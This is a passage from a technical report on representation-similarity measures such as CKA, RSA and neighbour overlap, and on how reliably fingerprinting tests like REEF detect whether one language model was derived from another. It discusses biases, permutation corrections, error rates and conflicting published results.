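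Some papers report the Jaccard version, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear on either list. Two lists of ten that share seven neighbours then score 7/13, or 0.54, instead of 0.70. Both versions rank the lists for any single prompt in the same order, but their scores are not interchangeable.

### How much the measures disagree

Klabunde and colleagues compared their models with four measures that share the same invariances: Procrustes, Jaccard overlap, the average cosine similarity of matching rows after the Procrustes rotation, and the size of the difference between the two models' similarity tables. They checked how closely the measures agreed on which pairs of models were most alike. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.35 on the Winogrande commonsense puzzles and 0.65 on the HumanEval programming prompts.

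The results for Falcon show what a correlation of 0.35 means for an individual model. On Winogrande, Falcon stood out from the other models on Procrustes and Jaccard overlap, but GPT-J and OPT stood out instead on the other two measures. This may be because a few dimensions of a language model's hidden state can have much larger values than the rest. Measures based on cosine similarity then mostly reflect those dimensions and can miss differences in the others.

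Nobody knows the true similarity of Falcon and GPT-J, so the study could not show which measure was right. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by building models whose similarities they could predict. They ran 24 measures through six tests on language, image and graph models. For the language tests, they fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on movie-review sentiment and sentence pairs.

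In two of the tests, a good measure should give lower similarity scores to pairs of models whose accuracy or individual predictions differ more. In three others, the researchers trained groups of models differently, and a good measure should give higher scores to pairs within a group than to pairs from different groups. In one of these three, the groups differed in whether they learned from correct or random labels. In another, they differed in how reliably a token in the training text indicated the answer, and in the third, in how many words of the text were swapped and replaced. In the last test, a good measure should give higher scores to nearby layers of a model than to distant ones.

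The table gives some of the results for BERT on movie reviews. The columns for predictions and layers show rank correlations. The other three columns show the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The bottom row shows what random scores would give for the same number and size of groups.

| Measure | Predictions | Random labels | Giveaway tokens | Altered text | Layers |
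|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Random scores | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |

Jaccard overlap did best of the four on predictions and giveaway tokens but worst on random labels and altered text, where it was no better than chance. None of the four tracked differences in accuracy on this dataset. Across all the language tests, CKA had the best median rank of the 24 measures, followed by distance correlation, a related measure that uses distances instead of inner products. The researchers recommend these two for language models, but CKA ranked eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

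Preparing the data can matter as much as choosing the measure. The benchmark included a version of Procrustes that skips the scaling to unit size. On the random-label test with BERT and movie reviews, this version scored 0.86, while the scaled version scored 0.49. The overall size of the vectors evidently carried information about how BERT had been trained, which scaling removed.

None of the six tests involves detecting whether one model derives from another, so the ranking is only indirect evidence for choosing a measure in a provenance case. The SmolLM2 tests are the closest to such a case, because all the models started from the same pretrained weights and the task was to tell siblings apart. On movie reviews, all four measures in the table scored 0.99 or 1.00 at separating siblings trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones. With giveaway tokens, CKA scored 0.87, RSA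 and Jaccard overlap 0.74, and Procrustes 0.66. These scores are much higher than those for BERT, and they suggest that the choice of measure matters less when training has changed the models a lot.

### Why random numbers can score 0.976

Tang and colleagues filled two 200 × 8,192 matrices with independent random numbers and computed their CKA. The score was 0.976, although the matrices were unrelated.

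The diagonals of the inner-product tables cause this. If the random numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, the inner product of a row with itself is about 8,192, while the inner product of two different rows is typically about 90 in size (the square root of 8,192) and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each table has 200 diagonal entries and 39,800 others. The squares of the diagonal entries add up to about 13.4 billion, and the squares of the others to about 0.3 billion. When CKA multiplies matching entries of the two tables, the off-diagonal products largely cancel, but the diagonal products are all large and positive, simply because each diagonal entry compares a row with itself.

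The same sums give the approximate score for any two independent random matrices with *d* columns each:

CKA ≈ *d* / (*n* + *d*)

For *n* = 200 and *d* = 8,192, this is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Adding prompts lowers it only slowly. Bringing the score of random noise down to 0.05 would take 19 times as many prompts as dimensions, or about 78,000 for a model as wide as Llama-2-7B.

A better solution is to remove the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses the same ratio as before but replaces HSIC with an unbiased estimator in all three places. Write *K̃* and *L̃* for the tables with their diagonal entries set to zero, and sum(·) for the total of all the entries in a table:

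HSICᵤ(*K*, *L*) = [ tr(*K̃L̃*) + sum(*K̃*) sum(*L̃*) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 sum(*K̃L̃*) / (*n* − 2) ] / ( *n*(*n* − 3) )

The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the centring. On the same random matrices, the debiased score was 0.001. The score can also fall slightly below zero, which means there is no sign of similarity.

This bias is smaller for real hidden states than for random numbers, because hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The formula would give random noise with as many dimensions as Llama-2-7B's hidden states a score of 0.95 on 200 prompts, yet REEF's unrelated models scored only about 0.2 on TruthfulQA with ordinary CKA. In Tang and colleagues' comparison of 14 models, debiasing also lowered the average score for related pairs, from 0.843 to 0.801. The gap between related and unrelated pairs therefore grew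 only from 0.125 to 0.155, which was not enough to make an unclear result clear. There is still little reason not to debias, since it takes almost no extra computation.

### Wider and deeper models score higher

The bias is a bigger problem when an examiner compares a suspect with several candidates of different sizes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with the width of the models and the number of layers searched, even if the models are no more alike.

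The width effect in the formula above can occur even when the models are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share a real but partial signal, and the number of prompts stays fixed, ordinary CKA climbs towards 1 as the representations get wider. Two models with a true similarity of 0.25 could thus score 0.5 or 0.9 depending on their width. Wide candidates therefore tend to score higher than narrow ones, even when they are no closer in descent.

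In simulations with random data, two of the four measures, CKA and Procrustes, gave higher scores as width increased. RSA scores stayed near zero, because RSA leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix and its correlation subtracts the average distance. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, which is about 0.05 for *k* = 10 neighbours and *n* = 200 prompts.

The depth effect comes from searching. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the models have *L*₁ and *L*₂ layers, this gives *M* = *L*₁ × *L*₂ chances to find a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated representations the expected maximum is at most

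μ + *C*σ√(log *M*)

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary and *C* is a constant. The margin above the average grows slowly. Going from two 12-layer models to two 80-layer models raises *M* from 144 to 6,400 but increases this bound on the margin by only a third. Still, the effect adds to that of width, and deep models tend to be wide as well. A fixed pairing of layers avoids the depth effect altogether.

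These biases affected a well-known finding from earlier work, that image models and language models become more alike as they grow more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 captioned images. Correcting for width and depth lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score with the image models from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.84.

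### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the two models' rows no longer corresponded. The method works with any similarity measure.

1. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05, and compute the real score *s*.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y* at random, so that each prompt in one matrix sits opposite some other prompt in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this *K* times, with *K* at least 200.
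3. Sort the real score and the *K* shuffled scores into one list. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(*K* + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Compute the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as *s*, divided by *K* + 1.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

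*s*_cal = max( (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose two pairs of models both have a raw score of 0.70. If the threshold is 0.40 for the first pair and 0.65 for the second, whose models are much wider, the corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.14.

Shuffling works because it removes the correspondence between prompts but leaves each model's vectors unchanged, so any remaining similarity must have some other cause. In the simulations, the test flagged unrelated data no more than 5% of the time, as it should at α = 0.05. The corrected CKA scores were also close to debiased CKA, which is reassuring because the two methods work differently. The debiased formula is quicker for CKA alone, but the permutation method is more useful for measures such as Procrustes, for which the examiner may have no correction formula.

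If the examiner has searched over layers, the correction must repeat that search for each shuffle. Each shuffle must apply the same new order of prompts to every layer of the second model. The examiner scores all the layer pairs for each shuffle and keeps the highest score, then compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best still inflates the result.

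The example has only four prompts, so the test can use all 24 possible orders instead of a random sample. Four of these orders, including the real one, give models A and C a correlation of at least 0.60, so the p-value is 4/24, or 0.17. For A and B, two orders give a correlation of at least 0.83, so the p-value is 2/24, or 0.08. Even the derived model's correlation is not significant at the 0.05 level, because four prompts are too few to rule out chance.

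Probe sets that mix several kinds of text require shuffling prompts only within each dataset. The test assumes that if two models were unrelated, any prompt could trade places with any other. But if half the prompts are code and half are everyday questions, almost any two models will separate the two halves. Shuffling all the prompts together destroys this shared division, which lowers the threshold and lets models pass merely because they both distinguish code from everyday questions.

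A low p-value means that two models arrange the prompts somewhat alike, which is unsurprising for models that have both learned from human text. All 204 pairs of image and language models were significant at the 0.05 level, so a low p-value cannot show that one model descends from another. The shuffled threshold gives the scale a sensible zero, but a baseline from unrelated language models is still needed.

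### Which measures to report together

Debiased CKA is the best choice for the main score. Ordinary CKA did best in the only broad benchmark on language models, and debiasing removes its worst fault. The benchmark didn't test the debiased version, so this recommendation combines two pieces of evidence.

RSA and neighbour overlap complement it well. RSA, with Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation, tests whether the result holds when only the order of the distances counts. Width hardly affects its chance level. Neighbour overlap captures fine detail that the other two can miss. Procrustes is worth adding only if there are more prompts than dimensions, or if the examiner applies the permutation correction.

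To reproduce or interpret the scores, a reader needs to know the type of distance, the number of neighbours, whether the examiner centred and scaled the matrices, and whether the examiner fixed the layers in advance or searched for them. Each score should also appear next to its shuffled threshold.

The measures will sometimes disagree, and the examiner should report the disagreement instead of averaging the scores. High CKA with low neighbour overlap may reflect only the broad layout that unrelated models share, though one model may still descend from the other. If all three scores are far above those for unrelated models, the match is unlikely to come from a quirk of one formula.

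## Testing whether one model was derived from another

A similarity score is evidence of descent only if the examiner knows what scores derived models usually get. Most published evidence on this comes from REEF, the CKA-based test that Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. Other teams that have since repeated parts of it broadly confirm the results for fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but the results for pruned models are in dispute.

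### The classifier that came first

Zhang, Liu and colleagues began with a different test. They paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, ran the texts through Llama-2-7B, and trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only the hidden states. They then applied the classifier, unchanged, to the hidden states of other models.

The reported accuracy is about 80% on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and about 50%, the level of guessing, on unrelated models. The detailed results for a linear classifier at layer 18 are slightly lower. It scored 80% on Llama-2-7B itself, 74–76% on four fine-tuned versions, and 45–51% on Mistral, Baichuan-2, Qwen-1.5 and InternLM. With Llama-2-13B as the source, the gap was wider, at 81–82% on related models and 43–53% on unrelated ones.

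They dropped the classifier for two reasons. Its input must be 4,096 numbers per prompt, but the Sheared-LLaMA models, pruned from Llama-2-7B, have hidden states of 2,048 or 2,560 numbers. It also stops working if someone reorders the hidden dimensions.

CKA ignores coordinates, so it can handle pruned and reordered models, but it cannot use a fairly specific sign of common descent that a linear classifier can. The classifier attaches one weight to each column of the hidden state, and the columns of separately trained models do not correspond. A classifier trained on one model would therefore fail on an unrelated model even if that model arranged the prompts in exactly the same way. If the classifier does transfer, the two models share a coordinate system, which separate random starts are very unlikely to produce.

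### The REEF procedure

REEF needs access to the hidden states of both models and no training. An examiner who follows the original settings does this:

1. Run the same 200 TruthfulQA prompts through the source model and the suspect model.
2. Save the hidden state of each prompt's last token at layer 18 of both models.
3. Compute linear CKA between the two matrices.
4. Treat a score above 0.8 as a sign of derivation and a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

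The two cut-offs describe the results of the first experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who compared Llama-2-7B with six models derived from it, including a 4-bit quantized copy and CodeLlama, and with six unrelated ones. The derived models scored above 0.8 and averaged 0.9585, while the unrelated ones scored below 0.5 and averaged 0.2361. Matching each layer with its counterpart raised the derived models' average to 0.9930. A nonlinear version of CKA gave similar results, so they kept the linear one, which takes less compute.

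No scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, so almost any threshold in that range would have worked. But the researchers did not derive the cut-offs from error rates, and there is no agreed way to interpret a score of 0.65.

### What the invariance theorem proves

The REEF paper includes a theorem that CKA does not change when someone reorders the columns of either matrix or multiplies a whole matrix by a positive number. The proof is short. Reordering the columns of *X* means multiplying it by a permutation matrix *P*, for which *PP*ᵀ is the identity matrix *I*. The table of inner products is then

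(*XP*)(*XP*)ᵀ = *XPP*ᵀ*X*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ

CKA uses only this table, so the score stays the same. Multiplying *X* by *c*₁ and *Y* by *c*₂ also leaves the score unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator of CKA by *c*₁²*c*₂² and the denominator by √(*c*₁⁴*c*₂⁴), which is the same amount.

The theorem is stated for "column-wise" scaling, but its formula has a single factor for the whole matrix, and stretching some columns more than others changes the score. The argument for reordering works for any rotation, since a rotation matrix also satisfies *QQ*ᵀ = *I*.

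Zhang, Liu and colleagues checked the theorem by reordering and rescaling Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Every score was 1.0000, as the algebra requires, so these changes will not prevent REEF from identifying a model. Experiments are needed to test whether REEF still works after fine-tuning, pruning or merging, which change the inner products themselves. Experiments are also needed to test for false matches, because the theorem only shows that reordering and rescaling leave a score unchanged, whether or not the models are related.

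### Fine-tuning

The original study scored six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, whose further training ranged from 5 million to 700 billion tokens. All six scored between 0.9947 and 0.9985. Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, scored 0.9962 after the full 700 billion tokens, about a third of the 2 trillion on which Meta first trained Llama-2-7B. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same six models and got scores between 0.9950 and 0.9998, including 0.9979 for Llemma.

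The original study also reported that direct comparison of weights failed early, with a similarity of 0.0250 for WizardMath-7B. The same comparison gave 0.9996 in the re-run. The original study therefore probably overstated REEF's advantage over weight comparison, at least for this model.

Results for other models vary more. In the original study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9411 with its coding version, and Mistral-7B scored 0.9344 with the mathematics model Mathstral. Zeng and colleagues, who standardised each hidden dimension before computing CKA, got only 0.816 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. With debiased CKA, Tang and colleagues got 0.674 for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint based on groups of neurons, reports CKA scores of 0.74, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.998 between Llama-2-7B-chat and four fine-tuned Llama-2 models.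 Two models with the same architecture but trained from scratch scored 0.37 and 0.42.

The near-perfect scores are partly specific to Llama-2-7B. The amount of further training doesn't explain the differences in scores, because Llemma's score barely changed after 700 billion tokens. A suspect that scores 0.75 may still be a fine-tuned copy, so an examiner should measure the scores of known fine-tunes of the same source before using 0.8 as the threshold.

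A score near 1 also leaves open how the two models are related. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two centred tables, and angles limit one another: the angle between models A and C cannot be larger than the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. It follows that if two fine-tuned models each score *s* with their common parent, and *s* is above about 0.71, their score with each other is at least

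2*s*² − 1

For *s* = 0.995 this is 0.98. Two siblings must therefore look almost as close as parent and child, as long as the prompts and the layer of each model stay the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues accept a related limit in REEF, which is meant to identify a model's root ancestor but not the generations in between.

### Pruning and quantization

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the matrices the same size. In the original study, three models pruned this way had similarity scores of at least 0.9985 with Llama-2-7B.

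Structured pruning removes whole units, so it can change the width and depth of the model. The Sheared-LLaMA models come in two sizes with three stages each. Their developers first pruned Llama-2-7B, then continued training it on general text, then tuned it on conversations from the ShareGPT dataset. The table gives the REEF score between Llama-2-7B and the model at each stage.

| Sheared-LLaMA model | Original study | Re-run by Tang and colleagues |
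|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, pruned only | 0.9368 | 0.6742 |
| 1.3B, after further pretraining | 0.9676 | 0.5726 |
| 1.3B, after ShareGPT tuning | 0.9710 | 0.4235 |
| 2.7B, pruned only | 0.9278 | 0.6310 |
| 2.7B, after further pretraining | 0.9701 | 0.6741 |
| 2.7B, after ShareGPT tuning | 0.9991 | 0.9992 |

Five of the six models would pass the 0.8 threshold in one study and fail it in the other. Further training raises the 1.3B model's score in the original study and lowers it in the re-run.

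The cause is unclear. Both teams report using 200 TruthfulQA samples and layer 18, and their scores for fine-tuned models agree to within about 0.002 on average, so a general difference in prompts or software seems unlikely. Layer depth could explain part of the discrepancy, because the 1.3B model has 24 layers and Llama-2-7B has 32, which puts layer 18 at a different relative depth. But scores also fell for the 2.7B model, which has 32 layers.

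The last row is odd in both studies. In the re-run, the 2.7B model scores 0.6741 before ShareGPT tuning and 0.9992 after it. By the rule about angles, the tuned and untuned versions could then score at most about 0.70 with each other. Tuning on conversations would have had to change the small model drastically and make its geometry almost identical to that of Llama-2-7B. Yet one of the weight-based comparisons in the same re-run barely changes, from 0.4070 to 0.4041. Something other than ordinary tuning probably explains the 0.9992, so it would be unwise to count it as a success for REEF.

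The baseline determines whether the lower scores would still reveal descent. A pruned model's score of 0.57 is far above the average of 0.24 that the original study found for models unrelated to Llama-2-7B. It is below the average of about 0.72 that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated pairs, although those pairs involved newer source models. An examiner testing a pruned model therefore needs a new baseline for the suspected source model and the scores of other pruned models whose parents are known.

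Zhang, Liu and colleagues also pruned Llama-2-7B themselves, without retraining it. REEF still identified the model after they had removed up to 90% of its parameters, or 27 of its layers, but the most heavily pruned versions were very poor at predicting text. A real suspect would have been repaired by further training, so Sheared-LLaMA is a better guide to that case.

Quantization doesn't change a model's width and should disturb the model less than structured pruning does. In the original study, the 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B was among the high-scoring descendants. In the re-run, though, versions of Falcon3-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-1.7B quantized with the GPTQ method scored only between 0.73 and 0.85 with their sources. The lowest score is about equal to the average for unrelated pairs in that study.

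### Error rates in later tests

Three later studies tested how often REEF gives the right answer by running it on larger sets of models with known histories. The results depend heavily on whether the studies used REEF to rank pairs of models or applied a fixed threshold to its scores.

REEF is fairly good at ranking a suspect model's true parent above other models. In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, it had an AUC of 0.968 at separating 22 pairs of a suspect and its documented parent from 337 pairs of models from different families. This means that a randomly chosen parent pair scored higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families about 97% of the time. The AUC was 0.951 when the negatives also included relatives other than the parent, such as siblings. REEF ranked the true parent among its top three candidates for 21 of the 22 suspects, but first for only 15.

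Zhang, Xu and Zheng tested REEF on LeafBench, a benchmark for fingerprinting methods, and got an AUC of 0.878. At a false positive rate of 1%, REEF detected only 62.7% of the related pairs. The second figure is more useful for judging an accusation of copying, because a false positive would mean accusing an innocent developer.

In the study by Tang and colleagues, REEF with a fixed threshold of 0.5 flagged all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. The average score was 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated ones, so the scores carried some information about descent, but applying the threshold discarded it.

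### Models with several parents

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, usually by taking a weighted average. EvoLLM-JP-7B was made by merging Shisa-gamma-7B, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002. In the original study, its scores against them were 0.9635, 0.9526 and 0.9374, respectively. The scores in the re-run were lower, between 0.89 and 0.93, but still above the 0.8 threshold.

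REEF's scores show that the merged model EvoLLM belongs to the Mistral family, but they don't establish that REEF can list a merged model's parents. All three of EvoLLM's parents are themselves built on Mistral-7B, and EvoLLM scores 0.9516 with Mistral-7B, higher than with one of its actual parents. The scores would probably look much the same if the developers had used a different set of Mistral fine-tunes, or only one.

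A harder test would be to merge two of, say, five close siblings and try to identify which two were used. This would work only if the small differences between the parents' scores and their siblings' were larger than the variation between sets of prompts. In the original study, the scores of EvoLLM's three parents differ by at most 0.026. An examiner can reasonably say that a merged model has an ancestor in a particular family, but needs other evidence to name every contributor.

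### Models trained to imitate another

A developer can also combine models without combining their weights. The developers of FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B and trained it to reproduce output probabilities from Llama-2-7B itself, OpenLLaMA-2-7B and MPT-7B. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this distribution merging and treat all three as source models. Comparing weights directly gave FuseLLM a similarity of 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B, 0.0194 with OpenLLaMA and zero with MPT. In the sense used in this report, FuseLLM derives from Llama-2-7B and was only trained to imitate the other two.

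One model's REEF scores were 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 with MPT. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count the last two as successful identifications. If that were right, REEF would detect imitation of a model as well as descent from it, and a high score would not show which had occurred.

Imitation can have added at most about 0.02 to FuseLLM's score with either OpenLLaMA or MPT. Llama-2-7B already had the rest of the resemblance before the imitation training. FuseLLM and Llama-2-7B score 0.9996 with each other, an angle of only 1.6 degrees, so they arrange the prompts almost identically. Llama-2-7B's own score must therefore lie between about 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA, and between about 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT.

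This calculation assumes the same prompts and layers throughout. Under that assumption, its result contradicts the study's first experiment, in which all six unrelated models, including MPT-7B, scored below 0.5 with Llama-2-7B.

The researchers also interpret similar scores in opposite ways. In another experiment, they trained a small model, 1.5-Pints, from scratch on the same 57-billion-token collection its developers had used. After further tuning, their model scored 0.76 to 0.79 with the developers' model, depending on the layer, and 0.98 to 1.00 with the version before tuning. They reasonably take this gap as evidence that REEF can distinguish a derived model from one trained independently on the same data. But they cannot also take 0.62 as a sign that REEF has found a source model, because two independently trained models scored at least 0.76.

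The study's second example of distribution merging is unreliable. FuseChat-7B draws on three much larger chat models, InternLM2-Chat-20B, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and Qwen-1.5-Chat-72B, and its reported scores with them are 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The paper reports the same scores, in the same order and to four decimal places, for the three Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B models. The duplication is in both the preprint by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and the published version. A copying error is by far the most likely explanation. Without these figures, the paper has no evidence for its claim that REEF can identify the sources of a merge across different model sizes.

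How much imitation raises a similarity score probably depends on what the student learns to match. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that classical distillation matches only the teacher's final output probabilities. Many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs, so a student with its own random start can match them without adopting the teacher's geometry. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) cites Baek and Tegmark's finding that distillation reshapes a language model's feature space and leads to specialised ways of reasoning. This is another reason not to expect the student to reproduce the teacher's internal representations faithfully.

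Other forms of distillation train the student's internal representations. Some match the teacher's hidden states at chosen layers. Relational distillation matches the distances or similarities between examples, which are almost exactly what RSA and CKA compare. A student trained this way could score very high without inheriting any of the teacher's weights. The developer would need the teacher's hidden states, so this is realistic for teachers with public weights but much less so for those behind an API.

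A model with "distilled" in its name often imitates one model and descends from another. Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared the attention weights of three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with those of the Qwen and Llama models DeepSeek had started from. The distances were between 3.4 and 4.8, far below 24, the threshold under which the method classifies a model as derived. These models therefore got their starting weights from Qwen or Llama, and they imitate DeepSeek-R1. Tang and colleagues include distilled variants among the related models in their tests. A high CKA score between such a model and its base is evidence of descent, but it does not prove that CKA detects distillation.

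Measuring the effect of imitation alone would require two student models with the same architecture and separate random initializations. One would learn from the teacher's outputs and the other from ordinary text on the same subjects. If the first had a clearly higher similarity score with the teacher, the difference would be due to imitation. Without this control, an examiner who has only hidden states should describe a high score as consistent with shared weights or with training to match the source model's internal states. If the weights are available, the examiner should compare them directly, although heavy pruning or further training can hide a real connection there too.

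## Telling shared origin from ordinary resemblance

Separately trained models can have similar internal representations without any copying or imitation. Tang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.774 between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, although neither derives from the other. They used debiased CKA, so the bias from having few prompts does not explain the score. REEF's published cut-offs put unrelated models below 0.5 and derived models above 0.8, so this pair's score is much closer to the range for derived models.

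A high similarity score is evidence of descent only if unrelated models rarely reach it. How often they do depends on the models and prompts used, and published estimates differ widely.

### Why separately trained models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow more capable, their representations approach a single shared model of reality, even when one network learned from images and another from text. Gröger and colleagues list similar training data, similar objectives and scale as the causes that earlier work has suggested for this convergence. Language models tend to have similar objectives and data, since most of them learn to predict the next token and their developers collect much of the same public text.

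If the hypothesis holds for language models, false matches will become more common as models improve. A threshold that separated related from unrelated models in 2023 could fail on models from 2026.

Gröger and colleagues' corrections for width and depth removed much of the evidence from CKA but little of the evidence from neighbour overlap. The corrections also weakened the evidence from Procrustes distance, whose correlation with capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A comparison of language models with video models showed the same pattern, though neighbour overlap rose with capability only for the two largest video models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours. Networks do not seem to converge on how far apart those neighbours are, because a version of CKA that responds only to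 short distances showed no alignment after correction.

Gröger and colleagues didn't show that CKA avoids false matches between language models, because they only compared language models with image or video models. They also tested whether similarity rises with capability, not how high it is. Language models could be very similar to each other at every level of capability and show no trend.

An examiner who uses neighbour overlap needs a baseline from unrelated models, just as with CKA, because the evidence that models converge is strongest for this measure. This is consistent with Wu and Khosla's finding that language models agreed much less about nearby sentences than about the broad layout. Their local score correlates distances within a neighbourhood, and Gröger and colleagues also found that models disagree about distances.

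### Seven models with no common ancestor

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues directly tested convergence between seven pretrained language models, none of which derives from another: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. On 200 TruthfulQA prompts, the debiased CKA scores of the 21 pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. The two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.798, among the highest.

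The researchers then kept the seven architectures but replaced all the weights with random numbers. The average dropped to 0.46. Most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and a few stayed higher.

Training raises the similarity by 0.23 on average. But 0.46 is surprisingly high for untrained networks, since debiased CKA is close to zero for random vectors. The score is probably this high because some pairs of prompts are more alike than others. Even an untrained network tends to give similar vectors to two questions that share most of their words, so the pairs with similar vectors will partly be the same in any two untrained networks. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a good part of the resemblance between any two language models comes from the probe set.

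The experiment also can't show which part of training matters. Tang and colleagues point to similar data, objectives and tasks, but separating these would require training models from scratch on text that does not overlap. In the original REEF study, the two separately trained 1.5-Pints models, which shared their training text, scored about as high as the most similar pairs here, which hints that data matters.

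When Tang and colleagues added the instruction-tuned version of each model, the 7 related pairs averaged 0.801 and the 84 unrelated pairs averaged 0.646, but the scores of the two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Any threshold low enough to classify the two versions of Qwen3-1.7B as related would also classify the two base models as related.

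Both models in this example come from the same developer, who may well have reused training data, so the false match is less surprising than one between rival companies' models would be. It is still a false match for provenance purposes, because a new model trained from scratch is not built from the old one.

### A misplaced threshold and a real overlap

In Tang and colleagues' larger test, which compared 14 source models with a pool of 56, REEF wrongly flagged all 672 unrelated pairs as related at the 0.5 threshold. The fault could lie in the threshold or in the scores themselves. For example, if every unrelated pair had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 and every related pair above 0.85, a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged every pair, but a threshold of 0.82 would have made no mistakes. If related and unrelated scores overlap, however, every threshold makes errors, and raising it to reduce false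 matches means missing more descendants.

Averages and a single error rate cannot show how much of each fault is present. The related pairs scored higher on average, so a threshold above 0.5 would probably have done much better, though the Qwen3-1.7B example shows that it would still have made some errors.

AUC is a fairer basis for comparison because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.4 to all of them would leave it unchanged, so a high baseline doesn't lower a method's AUC if the method still ranks the pairs correctly.

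REEF had an AUC of 0.878 on LeafBench, so an unrelated pair of models outscored a related pair about one time in eight. For that test, Zhang, Xu and Zheng used 65 models descended from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. *Reading Between the Lines* reports 149 instances in the full benchmark, but some differ only in their system prompt or an attached document search, neither of which changes the weights.

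At a false positive rate of 1%, REEF detected 62.7% of the related pairs, while a method from HuRef that compares weights detected 88.8%. Comparing weights therefore detected many of the relationships that REEF missed.

REEF's best accuracy on LeafBench was 89.4%, which may be only slightly better than always answering "unrelated". If the test compared every model with all seven base models, about six pairs in seven were unrelated, and that answer would have been right 86% of the time.

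He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, ran REEF on 29 pairs of models. Fifteen pairs were related, including quantized copies, pruned models and a distilled model. The other 14 pairs were models from different families. REEF had an AUC of 0.886 and detected 80% of the related pairs at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

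REEF's AUC of 0.886 means that the related pair scored higher in 186 of the 210 possible comparisons between the 15 related and 14 unrelated pairs. The errors all came from three related pairs, which scored higher in only 18 of their 42 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The other 12 related pairs scored above every unrelated pair.

The result is 80% detection with no false alarms among 14 unrelated pairs. A single false alarm would have been a rate of 7%, so the "1%" is not a measured rate. A method with a true false positive rate of 19% would produce no false alarms in 14 pairs about one time in 20.

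AUC can understate how well a method separates derived from unrelated models when a test pools several source models. Suppose unrelated models score 0.3 with source A and 0.7 with source B, while derived models score 0.6 with A and 0.9 with B. A separate threshold for each source would classify every model correctly. But the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the models derived from A score below those unrelated to B. REEF might therefore reach an AUC above 0.878 with a separate baseline for each source, though overlap like that of Qwen3-1.7B would remain.

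### Why published REEF scores conflict

The original paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues reports an average score of 0.24 for unrelated models. Tang and colleagues report averages about three times as high. The table compares the results, all computed with ordinary CKA, the version REEF uses. The studies all describe the same basic settings of 200 TruthfulQA prompts and, for their main scores, layer 18.

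| Study | Source models | Models unrelated to the source | Scores of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Six, including Mistral-7B, Baichuan-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B | Average 0.24 |
| Zhang, Xu and Zheng | Llama-2-7B | Seven, including Mistral-7B, InternLM2.5 and GPT2-Large | 0.19 to 0.24 |
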